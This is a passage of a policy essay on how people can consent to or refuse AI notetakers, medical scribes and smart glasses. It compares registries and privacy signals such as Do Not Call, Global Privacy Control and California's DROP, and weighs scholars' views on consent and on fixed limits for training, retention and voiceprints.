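Kuo and colleagues tried this for five days in six servers. Participants wrote 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. The examples sometimes changed people's minds. One group became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after members saw how dismissive its answers were. Another accepted a task that mentioned religion because the examples showed the bot handled the subject appropriately. Of the 31 participants, 30 wanted to keep using the system.

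Those 31 people belonged to servers with 594 members. In a friends' server, all five members took part, but in a university club's server only six of 429 did. One participant reported that a proposal needed at least three votes, so three people could change how the bot treated more than 400 others. The researchers had recruited a small group in each server for a short trial, so a permanent system might attract more voters, or fewer once the novelty wore off.

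The votes also covered only what the bot does, and people would need to agree to more than that. One approved task is to post an animated image whenever someone says something "questionable or suspicious", so the bot has to examine what members write, including those who didn't vote. If a proposal also stated which messages the bot reads and how long it keeps them, members could decide how the bot handles their messages as well as whether to have it.

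### Making approval trustworthy

Institutions that approve an AI often benefit from it. Kansas gave its medical leaders early access to Abridge and helped the company improve the product, and one of the evaluation's nine authors was affiliated with Abridge. The evaluation included questions for clinicians about their workload but none for patients. Patients would have good reason to want a second opinion, though this doesn't show that the hospital chose badly. In Zurich, the faculty ethics commission that had reviewed the proposal also answered the complaint about it.

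Publishing decisions would make such conflicts easier to see. If Zurich's committee had published its recommendations in 2024, the moderators could have learned about the planned experiment before it began. A hospital could publish who chose its AI scribe, what data the vendor may keep and what worried the reviewers. Few patients would read this, but journalists, patient groups and rival vendors might.

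Audits could help with the problem Hurst identified, that reviewers can't foresee what an AI will write. Jaidka and Ahmed could analyse the Zurich comments only because Reddit let the moderators release them, but a much smaller check would have revealed the problem. A committee could have asked for ten random comments after the first week, and wouldn't have needed to understand language models to check them. If 43% of comments claimed a personal identity or experience, a sample of that size would have included at least one such comment more than 99% of the time. For a notetaker, an auditor could check whether the vendor has deleted recordings when it promised to, although this takes technical skill and access to the vendor's systems.

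Representation is more difficult, because institutions know their own members better than the other people recorded by their AI. American research boards must include at least one person with no other connection to the institution, and a hospital could reserve places for patients. But people who might phone a company next year have no elected representative, and a patient on a hospital committee can't speak for someone's visiting sister whose illness comes up in conversation. Reviewers can at least consider such people, for example by requiring an AI scribe to leave relatives' details out of the notes.

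Members of an institution may also lack the protection of being able to leave. Someone who dislikes a Discord server's bot can usually find another server, but a pupil can't easily change schools, and a patient in a small town may have only one clinic. Accepting the AI that the institution has approved then becomes a condition of getting an education or seeing a doctor. The right to refuse matters most for these people, even if few patients currently refuse in front of their doctor.

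Institutional approval could make the right to refuse easier to use. When a competent body has checked the contract, a patient doesn't need to evaluate data storage and only has to decide whether she minds the AI scribe. The institution can also guarantee an alternative, such as handwritten notes, and let people refuse through the front desk or the personnel department instead of telling the doctor or manager. Colleagues might still guess who had refused, so the institution would have to protect objectors from retaliation.

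### Conversations that no institution governs

Friends at dinner, couples on a first date and strangers who pass someone wearing smart glasses have no hospital, employer or board to decide for them. When two companies meet, each may have its own rules, while a private phone call is subject only to the law. A restaurant or museum could set rules for its visitors but would struggle to spot an app on a phone.

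Private group chats are a harder case because they resemble small communities whose members could vote on an AI agent, much as the Discord users did. In the chats that Borges and Gill describe, though, the agent and its memory belonged to Borges alone. His friends could have voted to remove the agent, and he would probably have respected their decision, but they couldn't have made him delete what it had already stored, or even checked whether he had.

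## Could one standing refusal replace many separate ones?

Friends at dinner have no committee to decide for them, and few want to start the evening by asking whether anyone's glasses are listening. A standing refusal would let them object once, in advance, and everyone would have to respect that objection from then on. The idea is appealing because in the browser experiment, one choice for the whole browser left people much better off than a banner on every site.

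A standing refusal can be an entry in a registry or a signal from a person's own device. A registry lists people who have refused, and anyone who wants to call them or sell their data has to check it. With a signal, the device tells whoever it is dealing with that the person refuses, so nobody has to keep a list. Governments and engineers have tried both for phone calls and web tracking.

### Do Not Call

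Since 2003, people in the US have been able to refuse sales calls by adding their phone number to the National Do Not Call Registry for free. Telemarketers must remove listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) reports 258.5 million active registrations at the end of September 2025. New Hampshire had 96 registered numbers for every 100 residents, and Alaska, the lowest-ranked state, had 57. One person can register several numbers, so fewer people have signed up than these figures suggest. But millions of people clearly will use a standing refusal if it is free and quick and promises to stop something annoying.

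Unwanted calls continue despite the Do Not Call Registry. The FTC received 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, about 48% fewer than in 2021 but 26% more than in 2024. Robocalls, which play a recorded message, accounted for 61% of them. Sales robocalls are illegal without the person's written permission, even if the number isn't on the registry, so many of these callers were probably breaking the law anyway. The FTC doesn't verify complaints, and many people never complain, so the figures don't measure how often callers break the rules. The registry most likely restrains companies that care about the law and does nothing to stop fraudsters, who have no reason to consult it.

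The regulator also has relatively few organisations to supervise, since about 9,400 to 12,100 accessed the registry in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025. Muse alone has millions of users, and no regulator could check whether each of them had consulted a list before a conversation. A registry for conversations would therefore have to put the duty on the companies that make the AI.

Exemptions would also weaken a standing refusal. A company may call a number on a do-not-call list if it has an existing business relationship with the person or her written permission. A similar exemption for AI in conversations would cover colleagues, clients and perhaps friends, who are the people most likely to bring an AI notetaker.

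### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

Web developers have tried automated privacy signals since the early 2000s. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read and act on. Nobody enforced it and few sites adopted it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, also calls it too complex.

Do Not Track, which followed in 2009, was far simpler. A browser told each site that its user didn't want to be tracked. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, notes that every major browser adopted it but that it never had legal force. Sites could lawfully ignore the signal, and they did. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* blames the failure on regulation rather than the technology.

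Global Privacy Control (GPC) is almost as simple, but its designers built it to exercise a right California had already given its residents, to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information. When someone turns GPC on, the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends to a website, and businesses that sell or share data must treat it as an opt-out. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes from this that designers of preference signals need to develop the technology and the law together.

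Rijo lists twelve states that required businesses to respect such signals at the start of 2026, including California, Colorado and Texas, though other counts are lower. California has enforced the requirement, fining Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

Many companies still seem to ignore Global Privacy Control (GPC). The privacy organisation webXray audited web traffic in California in March 2026, and The Record reports that Google allegedly ignored the opt-out 86% of the time. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* adds that 55% of the audited sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. All three companies took issue with the findings. Google's documentation says it shows only non-personalised ads when it receives GPC,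 so a cookie alone may not prove that a company sold or shared data.

The signal is also less reliable across state borders. MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026) reports US Senator Ron Wyden's claim that many businesses ignore GPC when a person's internet address suggests she is outside the state whose law protects her. In a video meeting with people in four states, the same problem would arise several times.

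On 4 December 2026, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), began formal rulemaking on a proposal that would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to honour the signal before they deploy the tracking technologies they use to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

A separate law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026). Until now, people whose browser didn't offer one had to switch browsers or install an extension. But the signal only has to be "configurable by a consumer" and easy to find (California Civil Code section 1798.136), so browser makers can leave it off by default.

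In the EU, websites already need people's agreement before they set tracking cookies, but a refusal signal could still spare people the consent banner. *SoK* treats it as an open question whether EU regulators will accept GPC. The signal also might not be enough on its own. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes a finding that turning on GPC cut one stubborn kind of cookie by 30% on average, and that people could cut it by a further 32% on later visits by also rejecting the banners.

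### California's deletion platform

California also has a registry, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened on 1 January 2026. It lets a resident tell all registered data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) to delete what they hold about her and stop selling it. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, and penalties for ignoring them began that month.

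DROP had 300,000 users by 2 June (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026) and more than 500,000 by late August (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026). By 24 November it had over 600,000, and brokers had made an average of more than 200 deletions per user (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026).

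Brokers report the deletions in that count themselves. According to Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on the blog of the privacy company Sirveil, the broker enters one of four codes for each request: record deleted, opted out of sale, exempted or not found. Even when "record deleted" is accurate, the broker may still hold information that the law exempts, information it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. It must also keep enough data about her to go on honouring the request. Independent audits start in 2028, and Tobin wants auditors to compare a sample of the codes with what brokers hold.

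DROP is still useful despite these gaps, because it replaces letters to more than 660 companies with a form that takes less than ten minutes. But an AI vendor's report that it had deleted someone's voice would be even harder to check, because that person may never have known that the vendor had a recording.

DROP also shows that a registry needs personal details from the people on it. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the platform converts these details into hashes, which are strings of characters computed from data such as an email address. The same address always produces the same hash. Brokers download the hashes, compare them with their own records and delete any matches within 45 days. People can get better matches by adding optional details, such as their phone's advertising identifier, so getting more of their data deleted by brokers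 can mean sharing more with the state.

### Matching a voice to a refusal

Suppose a legislature wanted a Do Not Record registry for AI in conversations. A person would enrol with something that identifies her, and any AI would check the list before taking in anyone's words. If the speaker was on it, the AI would stop or leave her words out.

A standing refusal would be fairly easy to apply to phone calls. An AI agent that places a call could check the number against a register before dialling. A restaurant's voice agent could look up the caller's number and pass registered callers to a person, if one is available. The system would make mistakes when people share a line, because a number identifies a phone and not the person using it, but it could check for a refusal without listening to anyone.

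An AI listening in a room often has only sound to identify people by. To check a speaker against a refusal list, software has to reduce the voice to a voiceprint, a set of measurements, and judge whether it is similar enough to one on the list. A data broker can look up an email address by matching hashes, but no two recordings of the same person are identical, so their hashes wouldn't match.

Someone who refuses AI processing of her voice would therefore have to give the registry her voiceprint. Every listening device would have to measure the voices of everyone nearby, including people who never registered. If the device sent those measurements to the registry, the registry would learn who was where. If the device stored the whole list instead, the objectors' voiceprints would end up on millions of devices. In the EU, a company usually needs people's explicit consent to identify them by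 their voices, so companies might still have to make the repeated requests that the registry was supposed to eliminate.

Matching errors make the problem worse. Suppose three million Americans registered, a little under 1% of the population, and the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate). A stranger's voice would produce an average of 30 false matches (3,000,000 ÷ 100,000), so the device would conclude that almost everyone it heard had refused. To stop wrongly for only one unregistered speaker in 100, the software could make at most about one false match in 300 million comparisons. A threshold that strict would miss more of the people who really had registered, particularly in a noisy restaurant. The device could compare voices only with those of registered people likely to be nearby, but then the registry would have to track where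 they were.

The problem depends on the setting, as the table shows.

| Setting | What could carry the refusal | Does checking it mean analysing her voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Her number | No |
| Group chat | Her account | No |
| Video meeting on her own device | Her account | No |
| Several people around one microphone | Her voice | Yes |
| Other people discussing her | Her name, if someone says it | No, but the AI has to process what they say about her |

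The last row is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues count people as non-users when an assistant handles information about them, even if they aren't nearby. If a woman describes her sister's illness to a doctor, the recording doesn't contain the sister's voice to match, and a first name would rarely be enough to find her on a list.

Web signals have a milder version of this difficulty. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary customers. Caleb visits a shop's website with GPC on but doesn't log in, so the shop has to stop selling the data tied to his browser but can't apply his refusal to his account. Noelle is logged in, so her refusal covers her account and even offline sales. The text lets a business offer people like Caleb the chance to identify themselves, as long as it uses the information only to process the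 refusal. Caleb can decline and still keep the protection for his browser, whereas a person who declined to give a voice registry her voiceprint would have no protection in a room.

### Refusing without a voiceprint

#### Meeting accounts

A video service could let account holders set a preference such as "no AI notes" and apply it before any bot joins a call. Each participant is already logged in, so nobody needs to recognise the person who refused. The service also receives sound from each person's device separately, so in principle it could give a notetaker everyone's words except hers. The other participants would still get notes, with gaps where she spoke, without her having to ask the host.

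California's proposed text contains two details worth copying. If a known customer has sent an opt-out signal and later logs in from a device that doesn't send one, the business can't treat the missing signal as agreement. Under a similar rule for AI, a colleague who had opted out would stay opted out when she joined from her phone. The business must also display whether it has honoured the refusal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". A participant who saw that message would at least know that the service had received her preference.

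Account preferences wouldn't reach Granola and similar programs, which never join the call. Their makers would have to check the other participants' preferences, either voluntarily or because a law required it. Guests without accounts would be in Caleb's position, and colleagues sharing a conference-room microphone would again depend on voice matching.

A preference that takes effect without anyone having to speak up would also show how many people object, because patients and colleagues who now stay quiet could refuse without social consequences. If they did, a rule that stopped the AI whenever anyone objected would stop it in most large meetings. Leaving out only the objector's words is more workable, though the notes could still contain other people's replies to the objector.

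#### Signals between nearby devices

A person could carry a phone that broadcasts "please don't record" over a short distance, and AI glasses or notetakers within range would have to respond. Like GPC, the message could be a single bit, indicating that someone nearby objects without identifying them.

Because the signal is anonymous, the receiver can't match it to a voice. If the receiver stops recording everyone, a stranger at the next table could switch off a deaf woman's captions. To leave out only the objector, it has to identify which voice is the objector's. Radio signals also pass through walls, and many children and some adults don't carry phones. If few people used the signal, broadcasting it might draw attention to them.

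A single signal asking every device in a room not to record could still work where little would be lost by stopping, such as when someone's smart ring is quietly taking notes at a party. The law would have to require manufacturers to make their devices respond, or most would ignore the signal, as most websites ignored Do Not Track requests from browsers.

#### Keeping only the owner's voice

A device could instead learn its owner's voice and discard everyone else's, so bystanders wouldn't need to register anywhere. Checking whether a voice is the owner's is much easier than finding one voice among millions, and it creates no record of who the others are. The device would still process their voices for a moment. Rewind proposed something similar for its recording necklace, which would also record people who had agreed aloud.

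Recording only the owner's voice suits glasses that answer the wearer's questions. It works badly for notetakers, because people use them to remember what others said, and an ambient medical scribe that dropped the patient's voice would miss the symptoms the patient describes. It can also still record other people's private information. If an owner asks a friend, "So you're leaving your husband?", the transcript will include the friend's news.

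#### Refusing training and other later uses

A standing refusal could allow the recording but restrict its later use. Vendors would have to check for a refusal before training a model on the transcript, and they would have days to do so instead of milliseconds. Finding one person's words across millions of transcripts would still be hard if the software had labelled her only "Speaker 2".

A simpler version attaches the refusal to the whole conversation. If anyone in a meeting had refused training, the service would mark the file and the vendor would leave it out of its training data. Nobody would have to work out later who said what. The host would still get notes, so an employee could refuse without taking anything away from her manager. If one person in 20 refused, independently of the others, vendors could not train on about a third of eight-person meetings.

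The mark has to stay with the file, which is hard to guarantee. Someone who copies a transcript into an email or pastes it into a chatbot would probably lose the mark without noticing. Rijo describes a similar weakness in GPC, where the browser's signal reaches the website, which then has to translate it for the advertising companies further along. Participants also can't tell from outside whether a vendor trained on a marked file, so this kind of refusal needs auditors with access to the vendor's systems.

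### The people who never register

Most people never use a standing refusal unless the nuisance is obvious. About 600,000 Californians, or 1.5% of the state's population, are on DROP, while California has 28.9 million phone numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. The comparison is unfair to DROP because it is less than a year old, but even at its average rate so far, about 55,000 sign-ups a month, it would take about five more years to reach a tenth of Californians, and sign-ups have slowed since August. Before DROP, most of the state's data brokers received few opt-out requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

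Like a data broker, an AI taking notes on a colleague's laptop is easier to miss than a sales call, so enrolment in a registry for conversations would probably look more like DROP's. Suppose 20% of people would rather not have AI take in their words, roughly the share of patients who said this about AI scribes. If 1.5% of people registered, all of them objectors, the registry would protect about one objector in 13. Those who registered would probably be the best informed, such as people who read privacy news.

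People who don't join the registry might end up worse off than they are now, because hosts could assume that anyone who minded would have signed up. Lawmakers could prevent some of this by stating that absence from the registry does not count as consent, so that hosts would still have to tell people about the AI and all-party recording laws would still apply.

An opt-in rule would reverse the default and protect everyone who never thinks about the subject, but it would be hard to satisfy in groups. Suppose 61% of people agreed, the same share who accepted cookies on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing. If each person decided independently, only 2% of eight-person meetings would have everyone's permission (0.61^8). Most of the people who hadn't agreed would be undecided or wouldn't have got round to answering, but the rule would treat them as refusing. The deaf woman would lose captions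 for most of the people at her table, and doctors would spend more time typing during appointments with patients who didn't mind the scribe.

Do Not Call suggests a compromise between the two, because American law sets different defaults for different kinds of call. A human salesperson may call people until they object, but a sales robocall needs their written permission first. AI in conversations could also have different defaults, depending on how the words are used. Live captions and notes that stay with the host could be allowed until someone objects, while vendors could have to get every participant's agreement before training on the conversation or keeping it for their own purposes. If participants rarely agreed, vendors would lose training data, but the people in the meeting would still have their notes.

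That loss affects users too. Speech software usually improves with more varied recordings, so people whose accents are rare in the data might get worse transcripts for longer. Vendors could pay volunteers to record such speech. This would cost more than collecting it from meetings, but the people recorded would know what they were agreeing to.

An opt-in rule for training would also give vendors a reason to keep asking for consent, and requests in every meeting would bring back the fatigue that a standing refusal was meant to end. California's proposed text would address this too by making a business wait at least 12 months after someone opts out before asking her to opt back in.

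## What limits should hold whatever people agree to?

A company that must respect a refusal can usually ask again later, and many people eventually say yes. Fixed limits restrict what the company may do with people's words even after they agree. Similarly, under food law, shops may sell people unhealthy food but not tainted food, even if the buyer agrees to it.

### A yes that grants only a little

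Solove would combine fixed limits with a weaker form of consent he calls "murky consent". He thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, and that the law treats a click or silence as agreement because the digital economy couldn't run otherwise.

Lawmakers usually respond by demanding clearer consent, which Solove thinks can make things worse. A website that has only a visitor's silence has a weak claim to consent, so it has reason to be careful. When European rules made websites collect clicks, people clicked to get rid of the banner, which gave the website a record of consent that might embolden it to do more with the data. Solove doesn't test this prediction about how companies behave.

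His alternative is to accept doubtful consent but let it permit much less. Murky consent gives an organisation a weak licence, limited in scope and duration. The person can revoke it at any time, and a court or regulator can later declare it invalid. In return, organisations don't have to bombard people with requests. Four duties determine whether the licence holds.

### "Fine" on a sales call

Suppose a salesperson starts a video call by asking a customer, "OK if I use a notetaker?" The customer says "fine". The notetaker's vendor trains its models on transcripts unless the account holder turns this off, and the salesperson has never looked at the setting. The seller now relies on the customer's "fine" for its notes, and the vendor relies on it for its training data.

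The first duty Solove proposes is to *obtain consent appropriately*. Riskier uses require more rigorous methods, and trickery is never acceptable. Notes on a sales call carry little risk, so a spoken "fine" is probably enough. Using the call for training needs at least a separate yes, which the vendor doesn't have because the salesperson only asked about notes. If she had added "it's just for me", she would have misled the customer, perhaps without knowing it.

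The second duty is to *avoid thwarting reasonable expectations*. The customer expects the seller to keep notes, but she would probably be surprised that the vendor's future products will be based partly on what she said. Solove uses almost the same example. If people don't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, adding a line to the privacy notice doesn't give the company permission, even if they click to accept.

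But expectations can shift as companies change what they do. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic went from training on users' chats only if they opted in to training on them unless they opted out. If every notetaker trained by default, a court might eventually decide that everybody should expect it. Solove's approach helps because it bases reasonable expectations on idealised social norms, not on what people actually expect, but judges would have to decide what the ideal is.

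The third is a *duty of loyalty*, which requires the organisation to put the individual's interests before its own, as a trustee must. Training fairly clearly breaches this duty, since the vendor benefits and the customer gets almost nothing. The duty fits the seller less well, because the seller's job is to get a good price from her. The vendor would also have to be loyal to two people who may disagree, for example if the salesperson wants to keep the transcript and the customer wants it deleted. The duty makes most sense as a limit on what the vendor does for its own benefit.

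The fourth is to *avoid unreasonable risk* to the individual or to society. Solove weighs the risk against the benefit, so ordinary notes pass. But the customer may mention that her firm is about to lay people off, or that she is having surgery in March. Keeping a full transcript for years after the sale adds to the risk and does little for either side. Her "fine" could therefore be valid consent to the notes in June but not to a transcript still on a server five years later.

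Training also makes the licence hard to revoke. Granola's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, says the company will not remove de-identified data from a model after training, because that may require retraining the whole model. De-identifying the data, which means removing what points to a particular person, lowers the risk to the customer, but she still cannot have it taken out of the model if she changes her mind after training.

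### Five rules, and who follows them

A company designing a notetaker needs something more concrete than loyalty. Solove doesn't draft rules for conversations, but his duties suggest at least five:

1. Vendors don't train on the words of non-users.
2. Vendors delete recordings and transcripts after a short period.
3. Nobody makes voiceprints of the people in a conversation.
4. Nobody analyses people's emotions without telling them.
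5. Anyone in the conversation can have their words deleted.

In 2026, companies and lawmakers had adopted parts of these rules, but hardly any of them completely.

#### Training

Fireflies, a competitor of Granola, comes closest to following the first rule. In its *Updates to Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the company promises not to train AI models on meeting content and forbids its suppliers to do so. The promise covers the whole meeting, so it should protect people without accounts too. However, Fireflies still allows itself to create de-identified data for "product improvement".

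Granola's policy describes the people whose de-identified data it trains on as "opted in", although that setting is the default outside its Enterprise plans. Granola also promises some clinics that it won't train on patients' health information without the "User's express consent", but the user is the clinic, not the patient.

None of the American or European laws discussed so far bans this training outright. In California, a vendor that uses conversations for its own purposes is easier to sue, as Otter found.

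#### Retention

According to Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works*, the company stores notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deletes them, and offers custom retention periods only on Enterprise plans. Fireflies advertises "zero data retention" for meeting content, but this promise applies only to its outside suppliers.

Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data only for as long as they need it for their purpose, and consent can't remove this limit. But the law doesn't set a number of days, and a salesperson can nearly always find a reason to keep a transcript longer.

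#### Voiceprints

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is the best-known American law on voiceprints. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* notes that the act classes them with fingerprints and iris scans. A company needs written consent to collect voiceprints, so a signature is usually enough to satisfy the law. But the company may not sell or otherwise profit from them, even with consent. It must also destroy them within three years of its last contact with the person.

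National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note-Takers* (2026) describes *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, a class action alleging that Fireflies collected voiceprints from non-users without the notice, written consent and retention safeguards that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires. Fireflies acknowledged in a March 2026 update that some suppliers may temporarily process voice characteristics to tell speakers apart, but said that they don't do this to identify anyone and that Fireflies doesn't store the results on its own servers.

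A sensible rule would allow software to compare voices during one call to label the speakers in a transcript, as Fireflies describes. But recognising the same customer next month requires a lasting voiceprint. According to ZwillGen's *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs suing Otter allege that it uses voiceprints to identify speakers from one meeting to the next.

#### Emotion analysis

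Sellers have an interest in software that detects when a customer hesitates. The lawsuit over dental calls, which Holland & Knight summarises, alleged that RingCentral's phone service transcribed and summarised calls and analysed callers' sentiment without their knowledge. Because the suit relied only on federal law, its dismissal doesn't settle what state law would require.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools generally applies even if an employee agrees. Sellers who use emotion recognition on customers only have to tell them. These rules don't cover software that infers a customer's mood only from the words in a transcript, because it doesn't use biometric data.

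#### Deletion

Both vendors let account holders delete their data, but other people have to go through the account holder. If the sales customer wrote to Fireflies, the company would pass on her request and refer her to the seller. Granola likewise tells people to contact whichever organisation controls their data. This has some justification, since the seller may need a record of the agreed price, and a vendor shouldn't let strangers erase somebody's notes. But it means she has to rely on the seller, whose notetaker she wants to avoid, to get her data deleted.

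California's consumer privacy act invalidates any contract term in which people waive the rights it gives them, as *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) points out. Where the act applies, a customer can't sign away her right to have her data deleted, even if she agrees to terms of service that waive it.

### Elvy's case for better consent

Elvy supports much of Solove's proposal but objects to his sliding scale, which requires rigorous consent only when the risk is high. She points out that it is unclear what counts as high risk. The sales call, for example, seems harmless until the customer mentions her surgery. Elvy argues that if a company relies on consent at all, that consent should be meaningful whatever the risk.

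She takes her test from *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case about whether customers of an in-flight Wi-Fi company had agreed to an arbitration clause in its online terms. Adapted to privacy, it asks four questions:

1. Did the person know that by going ahead she would be subject to the company's data practices?
2. Did the design make the privacy terms easy to find?
3. Did the way she agreed obscure important terms?
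4. Did the company draw her attention to terms that differ from what she would normally expect?

The vendor in the sales call fails at least the first and last questions, because the customer heard nothing about its data practices. Under *Berkson*, a person can consent to some terms and not others, so the customer's "fine" would cover the notes but not the training. Solove's duties lead to the same result.

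The two approaches differ if the vendor asks properly. Suppose the vendor showed the customer a one-sentence notice before the call that it would train on the transcript, with equally prominent buttons to accept and refuse. If she accepted, Elvy's test would probably treat her consent as meaningful. Solove would still ask whether the training served her interests and what would happen if she changed her mind. Elvy doesn't rule out such limits, because she agrees that the law should sometimes reject consent as a justification for harmful practices.

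The *Berkson* questions are mostly about what the company showed people, which is a weakness because people can see a clear notice and still misunderstand it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with parents, 85% agreed afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms, but only about a third passed the quiz, even counting those who passed on a second try.

### Frischmann and Rajtmajer's defence of choice

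Frischmann and Rajtmajer would make companies prove that people understood what they agreed to. They criticise both scholars who would replace consent with fixed rules and those who would tolerate murky consent. They argue that companies can afford to check people's understanding, since many already make staff complete similar exercises in online ethics training.

A defence of individual choice can be harder on companies than Solove's proposal, because the vendor on the sales call would get no licence. It also respects the choice of a customer who understands the training and is happy to agree to it.

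But understanding the terms may not change many people's answers. Among the parents who could consent regardless of their quiz score, 31 of the 32 who passed consented, about the same rate as those who failed. Perhaps the terms were acceptable, and the parents who failed would have agreed even if they had understood them. Or perhaps parents in a paid study had little reason to refuse an app their child didn't use. Only 32 parents passed, so understanding could still have a modest effect.

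### What fixed limits could cost

#### Some people want the deal

A student who can't afford a notetaker may be glad to get one in exchange for training data, and a ban would take that option away. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), a survey of the problems with consent across American law, sets out the economic version of this argument. It holds that people want different things, so a variety of terms and prices may suit them better than one rule. It also holds that there is limited evidence that many firms take unfair advantage, and that people who won't pay for privacy may not value it much.

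This is a strong objection to limits on what users do with their own data. It is much weaker against limits that protect non-users, because the student is trading away other people's words as well as their own. Levinson and Pozen note that deals are usually presumed to be good for society, but not when they burden people who never agreed to them.

A rule could therefore let account holders offer their own words for training and leave out everyone else's. This looks feasible on a video call, because Granola's desktop app captures the user's microphone and the meeting audio as separate sources. It would be harder in a room with one microphone. Some non-users would also gladly contribute, and a vendor could invite them separately.

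#### Regulators may choose worse

People know things about their own lives that regulators don't. Suppose a regulator, with office meetings in mind, limited the storage of transcripts to 30 days. A man with a brain injury might rely on searching last year's conversations to remember what his doctor told him, and he would lose that ability. Limiting only the copy on the vendor's servers would let him keep his own, but it would also let a salesperson keep her transcripts.

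Levinson and Pozen observe that people's views on replacing consent depend partly on what they expect to replace it, and that consent became so popular partly because people distrust other decision-makers. They think the case for keeping consent is weakest when it is mainly a means to some other end and consistently fails to achieve that end. They suggest that data privacy law could rely almost entirely on mandates, prohibitions and permissions instead. In sexual relationships, by contrast, consent is part of what makes the relationship valuable, so no rule could replace it.

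Conversations have something of both. Choosing who hears us is part of what makes a conversation private, and a regulator that decided who may join a dinner would be oppressive. Few people care in the same way about choosing how many days a server keeps a file. That favours leaving the AI's presence to people's consent and applying most of the fixed limits to data processing.

#### Vague duties invite lawsuits

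Solove wants organisations to feel uneasy when they use people's data, as if they were "walking a minefield". He expects companies to ask for clear rules, but he thinks courts and regulators should work out what is reasonable case by case.

Large vendors can afford lawyers to help them work out unclear legal duties, but two people building a captioning app for deaf users probably can't, and may decide not to launch it. The uncertainty also hurts the people those duties protect. The court took a year from Brewer's first complaint to decide that the main claims against Otter could go ahead, and nobody yet knows whether they will succeed.

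Specific rules are easier to follow but can forbid things nobody meant to forbid. A complete ban on voiceprints would rule out an app that tells a blind woman which of her friends is speaking. It is probably best to use specific rules, with exceptions like this one, for practices regulators already understand, and to keep the four duties for practices nobody has thought of. Enforcement by a regulator would also be gentler than class actions, because a regulator can warn a small company before fining it.

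#### Asking is a form of respect

A host who asks "do you mind?" treats the other person's answer as important, even if neither of them has read the vendor's terms. Levinson and Pozen acknowledge that even very imperfect consent can reflect people's interests and leave room for autonomy, and that people may value it as a ritual. If the law treated these exchanges as worthless, hosts might stop asking, and fixed limits wouldn't replace that courtesy.

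Murky consent avoids much of this problem because hosts still ask permission. The salesperson can treat "fine" as a real answer and switch the notetaker off if the customer says "I'd rather not". Solove's limits mainly restrict what else the customer's answer permits.

### The requests worth keeping

Critics and defenders of consent agree that some requests deserve a careful answer. Solove wants pop-up warnings and steps that slow people down when the risk is high. Frischmann and Rajtmajer identify five contexts with a strong case for checking that people understand. Elvy would require meaningful consent for minor matters too. People can give a request proper thought if it is rare, well explained, and important enough to hold their attention.

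A psychotherapist might ask to keep recordings of a patient's sessions for training other therapists. A hospital might ask patients to donate recordings of their visits to research on how speech changes in early dementia. A company might ask a radio presenter to let it build a synthetic copy of her voice that answers phone calls. Most people would get requests like these at most a few times in their lives, so spending half an hour on each is reasonable.

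Some fixed limits would still be useful. The presenter's agreement could expire after a few years, so that one signature doesn't let a company use her voice for decades. The hospital could promise never to sell the recordings, and the therapist would have to continue treating a patient who refused.
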